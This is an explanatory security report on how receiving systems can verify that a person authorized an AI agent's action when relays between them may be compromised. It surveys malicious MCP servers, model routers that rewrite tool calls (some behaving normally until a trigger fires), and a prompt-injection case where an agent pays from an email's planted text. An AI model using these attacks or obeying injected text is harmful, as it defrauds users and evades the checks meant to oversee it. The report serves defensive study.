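# Verifying human authorization of AI agent actions when the systems in between may be compromised

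## How an agent's request reaches the system that carries it out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and other software carries out the plan through actions such as sending mail, editing files or moving money. The agent's request usually passes through several programs before it reaches the system that performs the action. These programs often belong to different companies, and any of them may be malicious or under an attacker's control. The receiving system, such as a bank, mail provider or database, must then determine whether a person actually asked for the action in the request it received.

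For example, a person who runs a small company might ask an agent to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,200 euros. The bank then receives an instruction to transfer 4,200 euros to a certain account. Five programs sit between the person and the bank. Each is a relay, meaning a system that passes the request or the reply along and could read or change it.

### The path of the request

The person types the request into a client application, such as a chat window on a phone. The client sends it to the orchestrator, the software that runs the agent by planning steps, calling models and tools, and starting more agents. The orchestrator plans with a language model, which it often reaches through a model router, a service between the agent and the companies that run the models. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers to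 manage keys, reduce cost and keep a fallback when a provider fails.

The model uses the request and the invoice to produce a tool call, a short structured message that names an action and its details, in this case a payment of 4,200 euros to a specific account number. The orchestrator passes the job to a sub-agent that handles payments. The sub-agent sends the call to a tool server, a program that lets agents take actions such as paying a bill. The tool server converts the call to the format the bank's interface accepts, adds a credential and submits it. The bank is the executing endpoint, because its system moves the money.

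Agents and tool servers commonly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project behind the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The directory of Anthropic's Claude assistant lists over 950 MCP servers, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Real installations are often larger than the invoice example. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes deployments with several clients and servers, separate authorization servers, and further databases and services behind them.

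The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the host, the application that contains the agent, responsible for handling consent. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host also keeps the full conversation, and a tool server receives only the context it needs. This helps privacy, but it means the tool server gets a payment call without the sentence the person typed, and the bank may get even less. A tool server can ask for confirmation midway by replying that it needs input, and the client then repeats the original call with the person's answer attached. The answer passes through the same client as the request, so a client that can alter the request can also alter the answer.

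A compromised relay can read, change, drop or resend anything that passes through it. The effect on the invoice depends on where the relay is in the path.

| Relay | What it handles | What it could do if compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Client application | The person's words and any confirmation screen | Show one payment and forward another |
| Orchestrator | The request, the invoice, the plan, every tool call and result | Change the payee, start a payment nobody asked for, or drop the payment and report success |
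| Model router | Every prompt and model reply, in plain text | Copy the invoice and any credentials in the traffic, or rewrite the tool call in the model's reply |
| Sub-agent | Its part of the task and the credentials that come with it | Go beyond the task, or repeat the call |
| Tool server | The final call and the credential for the bank | Alter the account number, submit the payment twice, or use the credential for other payments |

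The model router is the easiest of these to overlook because it seems only to pass messages along. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, trace its power to one feature of its design. The router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the model's provider, so it can read the whole exchange. It can then rewrite a tool call while keeping the expected format. The agent executes the altered call, which it cannot distinguish from the provider's real reply. Researchers have already found routers that tamper with traffic this way.

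### Why encryption between neighbours is not enough

Every link on this path may use TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption that protects web browsing. TLS keeps outsiders from reading or changing data on a connection between two machines. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures* that this guarantee covers only a single connection, and that a path may consist of several independent ones. If each program runs on its own machine, the invoice request and the call to the model cross six connections. Each relay decrypts what it receives and encrypts what it sends, so if the sub-agent changes the account number, the tool server receives the wrong number over a secure connection.

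Engineers met the same problem long before agents existed. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a network at M.I.T. that checked every packet on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But the check did not cover data in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. Operating system source files passed through it repeatedly. Some were corrupted, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

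The paper draws its end-to-end argument from cases like this. Some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a path, so a check at the end is needed however careful the systems in between are. The argument also applies to repeated requests. If the agent gets no reply from the bank and sends the payment again, the second request looks like a new message to the relays, and only a system that understands payments can recognise it as the same payment. Saltzer and colleagues allow checks along the way, mainly because they can improve performance. A relay that blocks an obviously wrong payment early is still useful, but the bank cannot rely on it.

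Two complications arise when the argument is applied to hostile networks rather than faulty ones. First, if an attacker controls the client application, the trustworthy end of the path has to be closer to the person than that application is. Second, the bank needs a stronger check. The M.I.T. gateway was broken, not malicious, so comparing a checksum (a number computed from the file) at both ends would have exposed the damage. A malicious relay can change the account number and compute a new checksum to match, so the bank needs a check that the relay cannot recompute.

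### Signatures, digests and bearer tokens

A digital signature is such a check. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can verify a signature, but nobody without the private key can forge one for a new message, even after seeing many valid signatures. The signer usually signs a digest, a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from the message and that changes if the message changes.

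The bank can repeat this calculation only if both sides start from the same characters, and software can write one payment in many ways. Amounts may appear as 4200 or 4200.00, and fields may come in any order. Both sides therefore need a canonical form, one agreed way of writing the request. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON, the text format that MCP messages use. It allows no spaces between elements, sorts the fields and writes numbers in one style, so 4200.00 and 4200 both become 4200. It does not change the characters inside text, so if two programs encode an accented letter in a supplier's name differently, the names look identical on screen but produce different digests.

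Let m be the payment instruction, C(m) its canonical form and H the hash function. The signer computes the digest H(C(m)) and signs it with the private key. The bank receives an instruction m′ with the signature, computes H(C(m′)) itself and uses the public key to check the signature against that digest. If a relay changed the account number, the digests differ and the check fails.

Relays on the web may legitimately reorder or add parts of a message, so the standard by Backman and colleagues lets the signer choose which parts to sign. Changes to the unsigned parts do not break the signature. If a signature covers the amount of a payment but not the account number, a relay could redirect the money.

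Most agent traffic relies on a weaker credential, the bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. A common example is an API key, the long password that one program presents to another. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that an endpoint receiving such a key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. If the tool server holds a bearer token for the company's account, the bank can conclude from a valid token only that the sender has it.

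This is the difference between authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorization determines whether that caller may take a particular action. The bank can authenticate the tool server beyond doubt and still not know whether the company's owner agreed to pay this supplier 4,200 euros. The model's decision to make the call does not authorize the payment either. Surapani and colleagues describe a model's output as a proposal that another part of the system must allow or refuse.

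### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem that arises when a program acts for others with its own permissions. It describes a computer company whose customers shared its machines. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

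The compiler had followed its instructions. It held authority from both the customer and the company, but could not specify which one it was using for each file. Security researchers call this kind of permission ambient authority. A program names only an object and an operation, and the system allows the operation because of which program made the request. The company tried to fix the problem by adding a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. At one point, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a single reference that both identifies the file and carries the permission to write to it.

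A tool server that pays bills is much like the compiler. It has standing permission to pay from the company's account, but someone else supplies the account number to pay. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* treats the confused deputy as a current risk and forbids a related shortcut, in which a tool server accepts a token meant for another service and passes it on unchanged. The service that receives the token may then process the request as if the token had been checked when it hasn't, and the request may be logged under the wrong party.

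### Whose authority is it?

Surapani and colleagues organize the overlapping authorities into what they call a principal hierarchy, where a principal is anyone or anything whose authority, identity or accountability matters to the action. Its five layers are the human user, the operator that sets up the agent, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tool endpoints. Legitimate authority starts with the human, and the operator may restrict it. In a well-built system, each layer passes on the same permission or a narrower one, which security engineers call attenuation. In the invoice example, the payments sub-agent should be able to pay this supplier but not access the company's payroll.

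The hierarchy shows who holds authority, and the paper warns against reading it as a map of the network. For example, the model router can rewrite the payment even though it is in none of the five layers and has no authority to pass on.

The same review also identifies a difficulty for the end-to-end argument. The bank is the best place to refuse a bad payment because checks there are hard to bypass, but it has the least evidence about what the person wanted, often seeing only who holds the credential. Checks close to the model have the most information about the task but are easier to bypass.

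### Three ways a relay fails

A relay's operator may be malicious. Xie and colleagues assume that a malicious operator of a model router can run any code on the machine, read its stored data and watch all its traffic.

An honest operator may also run hijacked software. Model Context Protocol warns, for example, that a tool server a user downloads and runs locally may contain malicious code. Whoever controls the program can use every key it holds, so signatures it makes after being hijacked are still valid.

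In the remaining case, prompt injection, nobody has altered any software. An honest agent reads text that an attacker has placed in an email, web page or document, and the text steers it toward the attacker's goal. Surapani and colleagues trace an example that starts with a harmless request to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction on the original task, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The bank can authenticate the caller but cannot tell that an email prompted the payment.

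These failures call for different defences. Checking that a relay runs the right program can expose hijacked software and constrain a malicious operator, but it does not help with the agent in the inbox example, which was running the right program. A signature from the agent's own key does not help there either. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, count an approval as a real second check only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it and it specifies exactly what is approved.

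### What the bank would need to know

Before the bank moves the money, it needs evidence tracing the payment's authorization to a person entitled to use the account. It also needs to know the exact amount and the receiving account that the person authorized. Many ordinary permissions are much less specific. For example, permission to send email usually does not fix the recipient. Tying an approval to the exact action that will run is called effect binding.

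The approval must also be fresh, because a relay that submits a genuine approval for 4,200 euros twice could make the bank pay 8,400. An expiry time limits how long a copy remains usable, but two copies sent within that time would both pass, so the bank has to record which approvals it has already used. The approval must also still be in force, since the owner may have cancelled the payment or settled the invoice by other means while the agent's token remained valid. Today's agent software gives the bank little help with these checks. Pollishetty and Cargill examined ten systems for running agents and found none that produces an approval record an outside party could verify.

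Published proposals try to supply the missing evidence in five ways:

- Signed software and remote attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of which program is running, would let others refuse to deal with an altered relay.
- A trusted authorization service, outside the agent's control, would decide on each call before the endpoint acts.
- Capability tokens, unforgeable credentials for specific actions on specific resources, would let relays pass on a narrower permission but never a wider one.
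- With a key that no relay holds, the person would sign either the exact payment or a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do.
- A transparency log, a public record that can only grow, would let outsiders detect any attempt to change or remove an authorization after the fact.

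## Documented attacks on tool servers and model routers

Security companies and academic researchers have documented compromised relays at two points on the invoice's path, the tool server and the model router. In most cases the attackers wanted credentials or a way to run their own code on the user's machine, but in a few they changed the action itself.

### How a tool server turns hostile

A tool server can turn hostile in several ways, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

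- A malicious package is hostile by design. It usually copies a known product's name or code so that people install it by mistake.
- A good package can go bad in an update, because its owner changes sides or someone steals the owner's right to publish.
- A changed tool description leaves the code alone. Each tool server sends the agent a text explaining what its tools do, and the model relies on that text to choose a tool. New wording can steer the model after the user has approved the tool.
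- A hijacked host runs honest code on a machine that an attacker controls, so inspecting the published package reveals nothing wrong.

Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, notes that attacks through tool descriptions and names exploit default trust and need no complex malware. It also describes a demonstration in which a crafted issue (a bug report) on the code-hosting site GitHub caused GitHub's official MCP integration to leak data from private repositories. This was prompt injection, as in the inbox example, and nobody had altered the tool server. The dated cases below involve altered code or exposed machines instead.

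### Smithery and postmark-mcp, 2025

Smithery keeps a registry of MCP servers and hosts many of them. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found that Smithery's build system did not confine a submitted project to its own files. They used this flaw to read an administrative credential from the build machine. Smithery used the credential to store finished server images, but anyone who held it could also run commands on machines throughout Smithery's account. The account contained more than 3,000 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers.

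To show the risk to users, the researchers recorded the traffic reaching one hosted server and found a client's API key in it. They reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Smithery did not limit which files a build could reach or what the credential could do. Its users could not tell whether a hosted server still ran its author's code. Most of the servers also relied on long-lived API keys, which a thief can use until someone replaces them.

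Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, maintains an official MCP server. In September 2025 a developer with no role in that project copied its code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Koi, a security company, noticed that version 1.0.16 contained one new line, which added the developer as a hidden recipient of every email an agent sent. Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world.

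The case resembles the invoice problem. The person authorized an email to one address, a relay added another, and the mail service received a well-formed request with a valid key. The service had no statement from the sender listing the approved recipients, so it had nothing to compare the request with. npm had no earlier check either, and it allowed an outsider to publish under the name of Postmark's project.

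Koi admits that its figures for the harm are guesses. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated that the attack affected about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, and one person or automated system can download a package many times.

According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded postmark-mcp on 15 September and released the harmful version on 17 September. That two-day gap also weakens the part of Koi's account that says the package had earned its users' trust over fifteen harmless versions. It makes postmark-mcp closer to a malicious package than to a legitimate one that later turned harmful. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove the copies already installed.

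### From LiteLLM to the fake exchange tools, 2026

By the end of January 2026, attackers were distributing a copy of an MCP server for the Oura ring, a health tracker. Straiker, an AI security company, found that the copy used a malware loader called SmartLoader to install StealC, a program that steals saved credentials. Users could find the copy through a GitHub search, an MCP registry or a recommendation, none of which showed whether its publisher was connected to the original tool.

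The LiteLLM compromise in March was more serious in one respect, because LiteLLM is a genuine and popular open-source model router, which companies can run themselves. Developers had downloaded its ready-to-run images over 240 million times by mid-2026, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* Attackers released two malicious versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, with code that collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. That code could also read and rewrite every request and reply passing through the router.

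Accounts of the cause differ. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, traces it to a publishing token that attackers stole through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. If Crosley is right, PyPI was in the bank's position, because it received a valid bearer token and had no evidence of whether the maintainers had approved the release. It is unclear how many installations took one of the two bad versions, since the download total covers LiteLLM's whole history.

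A wave of fake agent tools on GitHub peaked in April. It was part of a wider operation that Island, another security company, calls FakeGit. Island counted about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, which served the same loader as the Oura copy. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Public registries and catalogues listed these fake tools more than 600 times, so a listing did not mean that anyone had inspected the code. Island's figure of 14 million downloads covers the whole operation, so it does not show how many people installed a fake tool server.

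Attackers kept using both methods through the autumn. In June, OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, recorded an npm package with almost the same name as the official GitHub server. It sent out details of the user's machine as soon as anyone installed it. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports a September case in which attackers tampered with a genuine product, MemOS, which gives agents long-term memory, in two registries at once. The altered packages installed programs that sent developers' secrets to the attackers.

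A case from October combined the two kinds of attack covered in this section. *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes packages from a fake start-up programme called Apex Accelerator. The packages installed malware on Windows and macOS, and also redirected AI agents' requests to services that the attackers ran. Someone who had never chosen a third-party router could therefore end up using a malicious one. The attackers only had to change the setting that tells the agent where to send its requests, not the router's own code.

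On 2 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that the marketplace for Cursor, an AI coding tool, had offered a fake extension under the name of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Once installed, the extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a connection through which an outsider could reach it. The missing check was again one of origin, since a threat actor had published the extension.

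The security company Apiiro published the most detailed of the 2026 cases on 26 November. It involved two MCP servers on GitHub, advertised as tools for checking trading volume and reward points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. When an agent such as Claude or Cursor started one of them on Windows, the server installed a program that stole data and another that watched the clipboard. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that in Apiiro's test the malware launched before the agent called any tool.

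Many agents ask the user before they call a tool, but this did not prevent the attack because the harm came from starting the server. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) notes that the attack needed neither a bug in the agent nor prompt injection. The code came straight from a cloned repository, so scanners that inspect registry packages missed it.

The clipboard program replaced a copied wallet address with one of the attackers' 23 addresses. A person who pastes the false address and then approves the transfer has given a real approval for the wrong payee, and the executing endpoint would not detect a problem.

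Users had little chance of telling from the servers' popularity that they were fake. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to have been created in batches, and a bot had written nearly all of the code changes. The Hacker News reports that the 23 addresses received about $49,900 from February onwards, but that figure measures incoming money, not victims' losses. Apiiro published no count of victims.

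### Scans of public tool servers

Case reports give little indication of how many tool servers are unsafe, so several companies have scanned them in bulk. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) describes security company OX's scan of 15,465 MCP servers indexed in public marketplaces. OX found no vetting by the marketplaces. Some listings pointed to expired domains, and others to hosts behind consumer tunnels, services that make a private computer reachable from the internet.

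Anyone can register an expired domain and answer the requests that agents still send there. A tunnelled machine may belong to a hobbyist who switches it off at night. Expired domains and tunnelled machines make a hijacked host more likely, but neither is an attack. A scan of listings also counts a server with no users the same as one with thousands, and it leaves out the servers that companies run privately.

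VirusTotal (2025), Google's malware-scanning service, searched GitHub for projects related to MCP, used file names, dependencies and keywords to pick out 17,845 likely servers, and had an AI model review the source code of each one. The model flagged nearly 8%. A flag does not establish malicious intent, since careless code can look much like deliberately malicious code.

Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* gives reason to discount such flags heavily. In a similar sweep of more than 19,000 repositories, only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that the AI identified turned out to be exploitable. The company still estimates that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6%, contain a flaw an attacker could use. The number of compromised servers cannot be worked out from this estimate.

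### What 428 model routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a group of model routers misbehaved in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free routers from public communities.

According to Crosley, the researchers registered an account with each router and sent a coding agent's requests through it from a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any damage. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They counted a router as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or software dependency that an attacker controlled.

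The researchers also exposed planted credentials, known as canaries, to the routers to detect whether anyone used them. Some were keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, and one was the private key to an Ethereum cryptocurrency wallet.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a tool call to run malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the rewriting until a trigger occurred | 0 | 2 |
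| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. One of the two routers with a trigger behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other misbehaved only when the agent was working on a project in the programming languages Rust or Go and was running commands without asking the user, so both would have passed a short test. The researchers could not rule out triggers that their tests never set off, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

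The share is higher among paid routers (1 in 28, compared with 8 in 400), but the sample is too small to show that they are worse. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, a single case would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. Liu and colleagues conclude only that paying for access buys stability and does not prove that tool calls arrive unchanged.

Every case lacked a link between the tool call the model produced and the one the agent executed. According to Liu and colleagues, no provider enforces such a link cryptographically. The researchers built a malicious router and sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through four agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None of the four checked whether a reply was intact. The altered calls arrived in a valid format 100% of the time when the router rewrote a command, and 99.6% of the time when it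 substituted one software package for another. These numbers measure only delivery, and a permission prompt or sandbox could still have stopped the calls.

### Honest routers with compromised suppliers

Users can be at risk even if their router's operator isn't malicious, because routers often buy access from other routers. Crosley gives the paper's example of a developer who buys from a reseller. The reseller uses an aggregator, which uses the commercial router OpenRouter, which contacts the company hosting the model. The developer sees only the reseller, but every service in the chain can read and alter the traffic.

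To test this exposure, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators frequent. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens, the word fragments providers count to measure usage. The traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or an unrelated person had used the key.

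The researchers also set up poorly protected decoy routers on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys attracted more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts, many of them probably automated scanning. Other services then began sending real customers' traffic through the decoys. This traffic included about 2 billion tokens, along with 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions on 398 projects or machines. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. A hostile operator in the researchers' position could have run commands on those users' machines without trying to hide them.

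### Three defences on the client's side

Liu and colleagues then tested three defences that a user can install without help from the router or the model's provider. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A transparency log keeps an append-only record of requests and replies. Crosley reports the results, which all come from artificial samples the researchers generated.

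| Defence | Rewritten commands | Substituted packages | Attacks with a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None, as it blocks nothing |

The gate had a perfect score only against attackers who were unaware of it. When the researchers simulated an attacker who used an approved domain or a script already on the machine, every attack got through. Crosley also noticed that the paper describes the gate in one place as checking only domains and in another as checking packages too. A gate that checked only domains would miss a substituted package, because the package comes from the same trusted registry as the real one.

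Anomaly screening caught fewer attacks when the researchers allowed fewer false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 43.5% of rewritten commands and almost no substituted packages. The log does not prevent attacks, but it can show afterwards which sessions passed through a bad router.

All three defences examine the call that arrived but have no original to compare it with. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that the model's provider sign each reply, covering the name of the model, the tool, its arguments and a fresh number chosen by the client. Xie and colleagues instead suggest sealing the router inside protected hardware. A provider's signature would reveal a rewritten tool call, but it would not stop a router from stealing credentials that it reads in the request. It also would not show that a person authorized the action, because it would prove only what the model proposed.

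### Whether agents act on altered replies

The study of 428 routers left open whether an altered reply changes what an agent does during real work. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tests this with an experimental router and four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode). The researchers recorded runs without tampering on three software repair tasks. They then replayed the provider's replies, changing exactly one reply per run so that any difference came from the change. Each configuration had 1,200 runs, with 400 handmade malicious tool calls tried on each of the three tasks.

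The alterations had four levels of subtlety. The least subtle replaced the whole reply with a malicious call. The second kept the genuine reply and added the call to it. The third also rewrote the explanation to match the call. The fourth regenerated the entire reply so that there was no visible break between original and inserted text. None of the four agents blocked any of the malicious calls.

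Stricter settings made no difference. Claude Code has a planning mode in which the agent is supposed to only read files, but this restriction is just an instruction to the model, so a call inserted after the model had replied still ran. The automatic reviewer that some agents use to examine risky actions also failed, because the review requests travelled through the same router, which could rewrite the results.

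Users would have had trouble noticing the attacks, because the agent's task completion rate fell by less than one percentage point with two of the four models tested and by about seven with the other two. The zeros do not cover Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one. The researchers left that mode out, so the study does not measure how much human approval would help.

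They also tested two added defences on Claude Code. A list of approved domains and packages stopped between 31% and 44% of the malicious calls, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 100% for a similar gate. Differences between the samples probably explain most of the gap. Liu and colleagues used downloads and package installations, which such a gate is designed to check. In the later study, 123 of the 400 calls wrote or edited files, and many of these contain no domain or package to check. Between 30% and 44% of what the list blocked was harmless.

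The other defence had a separate language model review each call over a connection that bypassed the router. It stopped 39% to 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the model and the type of alteration. It never examined edits to existing files. These rates come from three tasks and a handmade collection of attacks, with one run per combination, and the researchers describe them as dependent on the configuration.

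### What ordinary relays deliver

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found far less tampering in tests of 20 routers that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers asked for ordinary code and installation instructions, screened the replies for suspicious packages, commands and addresses, and repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. They confirmed no injections in the 3,332 replies.

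If the replies are independent, the 95% upper bound on the injection rate p is about 0.09%, from (1 − p)^3332 = 0.05. But the replies came from only 20 services, and a service tends to be either honest or dishonest throughout. Liu and colleagues found injection at 9 of 428 routers, or 2.1%. At that rate, about two in three groups of 20 would include no service that injects, so the two results are consistent.

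The studies also sampled different markets under different conditions. Most of the routers in the earlier study came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Wu and colleagues mainly recruited services with an English interface that accepted a credit card or PayPal. They sent isolated requests without secrets and never executed a tool call, so their tests would not have triggered a router that attacks only when it detects an unsupervised agent or a valuable credential. For these reasons, they warn against combining the rates.

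In the first round, four services returned a total of 30 tool calls in response to requests that had switched tools off, and 24 of those calls came from a single service. The official interfaces returned none under the same instruction. The calls named a dummy tool that did nothing, and no such calls appeared in the second round. A relay might have removed the restriction, the model behind it might have ignored the instruction, or a conversion between formats might have caused the fault. Whatever the cause, the client received proposed actions that its user had ruled out, and only a check in the client would have stopped them.

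Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official interface did for identical requests. Hidden instructions added by the relay or inflated token counts could explain the surplus. Wu and colleagues could not determine which, but they confirmed that customers of one service paid for the extra tokens.

### How common attacks are among reputable services

No study here gives a rate for the large commercial routers. Crosley notes that Liu and colleagues count Amazon Bedrock and OpenRouter as routers but exclude enterprise and invitation-only deployments from their sample. Most of the 400 free routers they sampled come from two open-source templates, so these routers are less varied than their number suggests. Wu and colleagues did not choose the services they studied at random, and they withheld the names.

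Reports on tool servers cover only the hostile packages that someone noticed, and the total number of packages in use is unknown. Several of the companies that publish these reports also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Koi, for example, ends its report on postmark-mcp by recommending its own product. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with estimates of an attack's reach, but not to doubt the altered line of code, which anyone with a copy of the package can inspect.

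Liu and colleagues' test could also miss credential theft, because a relay that only copies credentials changes nothing its users can observe. They detected theft only when the thief used credentials they had planted. A router that stored the credentials for later use would have appeared clean.

The LiteLLM compromise also showed that a good reputation gives limited protection against hijacking. In October 2026, a public database added eleven security advisories about LiteLLM. Crosley explains that one concerned a flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send its own provider keys to a destination the user chose. The developers had begun releasing fixes on 9 August. The advisory documents the flaw but not how many people exploited it.

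Attackers look for model routers. *InferD* (2026) describes a decoy that imitated a LiteLLM installation and recorded the requests it received. Strangers sent it a program designed to collect credentials from secret managers, the services in which companies store passwords and keys. A more capable version arrived three days later. The program would have sent the stolen data out in the router's ordinary replies, so a monitor looking for unusual outgoing connections would have missed it. Because the decoy never ran the program, its records show what the senders intended but not whether the same requests succeeded against real companies.

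## The case for verifying the relays: code signing and attestation

The most direct response to a compromised relay is to verify the relay itself. If every program between the person and the bank provably ran known code that passed messages on unchanged, the bank would receive the payment exactly as it left the client. In symbols, if relay i applies fᵢ to each message and every fᵢ leaves the message m unchanged, the bank receives fₙ(… f₂(f₁(m))) = m.

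Verified relays would also protect secrets. A bank that compares an instruction with a signed original will notice a changed account number, but not that a model router copied the company's API keys along the way. Xie and colleagues argue that rewritten tool calls, substituted packages, attacks with a hidden trigger and stolen credentials all depend on the router's access to plain text, so removing that access stops all four. The bank and the model's provider would not have to change their systems.

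Users can get evidence about relays in two ways. They can use code signing to check where a program came from before installing it, and remote attestation to check which program a distant machine is running.

### From source code to signed package

Code signing applies the signatures and digests described earlier to software:

1. A build system turns the source code into a package, the file that users install.
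2. The build system computes the package's digest.
3. The publisher signs the digest with a private key and releases the signature with the package.
4. Before installation, the user's software computes the digest of the file it received and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

If someone alters the package on a download site, the signature check fails. But the user has to know the publisher's real public key, and the publisher has to keep the private key safe for as long as people trust it.

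Sigstore, a public signing service for open-source software, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. Many projects build and publish through a workflow, an automated script on a platform such as GitHub. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it an identity token, a signed statement that names the repository and the workflow. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. The workflow signs the package while the certificate is valid, and a public log records the signature. Users can check that a package came from a particular workflow in a particular repository without having received a key from its author.

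npm uses the same kind of token to decide who may publish. In a feature called trusted publishing, a maintainer registers a repository and a workflow, and npm accepts automated releases only from that workflow, as GitHub (2025) announced. Datadog Security Labs explains that npm checks the token against the registered details and exchanges it for a short-lived credential with narrow publishing rights. The project no longer has to store a publishing token that a thief could use months later.

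Packages published this way also carry build provenance, a signed record of which system built the package and from which source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing software builds, grades how far users can trust that record. At Build Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and authenticates the provenance. At Build Level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing one another or reaching the key that signs provenance. SLSA (2026) places npm's built-in provenance at Level 2.

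### What the registries require today

npm checks who is publishing but does not require provenance or a signature from the author. After a worm spread through the registry in September 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, planned to allow three ways of publishing. According to heise online's *After major npm attack*, maintainers could publish from their own machines with two-factor authentication, use a time-limited token or use trusted publishing. By January 2026 GitHub had revoked long-lived tokens, as a package maintainer recounts on philna.sh (2026).

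According to GitHub (2026), npm also now freezes publishing from high-impact accounts for 72 hours after their email address changes, and version 12 of its installer runs a package's installation scripts only if the user approves them. With staged publishing, npm holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Since September, the maintainer has also had to wait for a malware scan to finish, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

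Trusted and staged publishing are the strongest of these protections, but both remain optional, as InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out. A client that refused every package without provenance would therefore reject many legitimate ones.

For a decade npm has declined to support author signatures, even as an option. InfoQ quotes a critic who described paying eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author. With a password reset, the buyer could have sent code to roughly 70,000 companies. Control of the email address would not have been enough if those companies had required a signature from the author's own key. Another developer replied that Linux distributions, which do sign packages, are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and updates arrive after a delay. The developer added that a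 compromised build system will sign a compromised package too.

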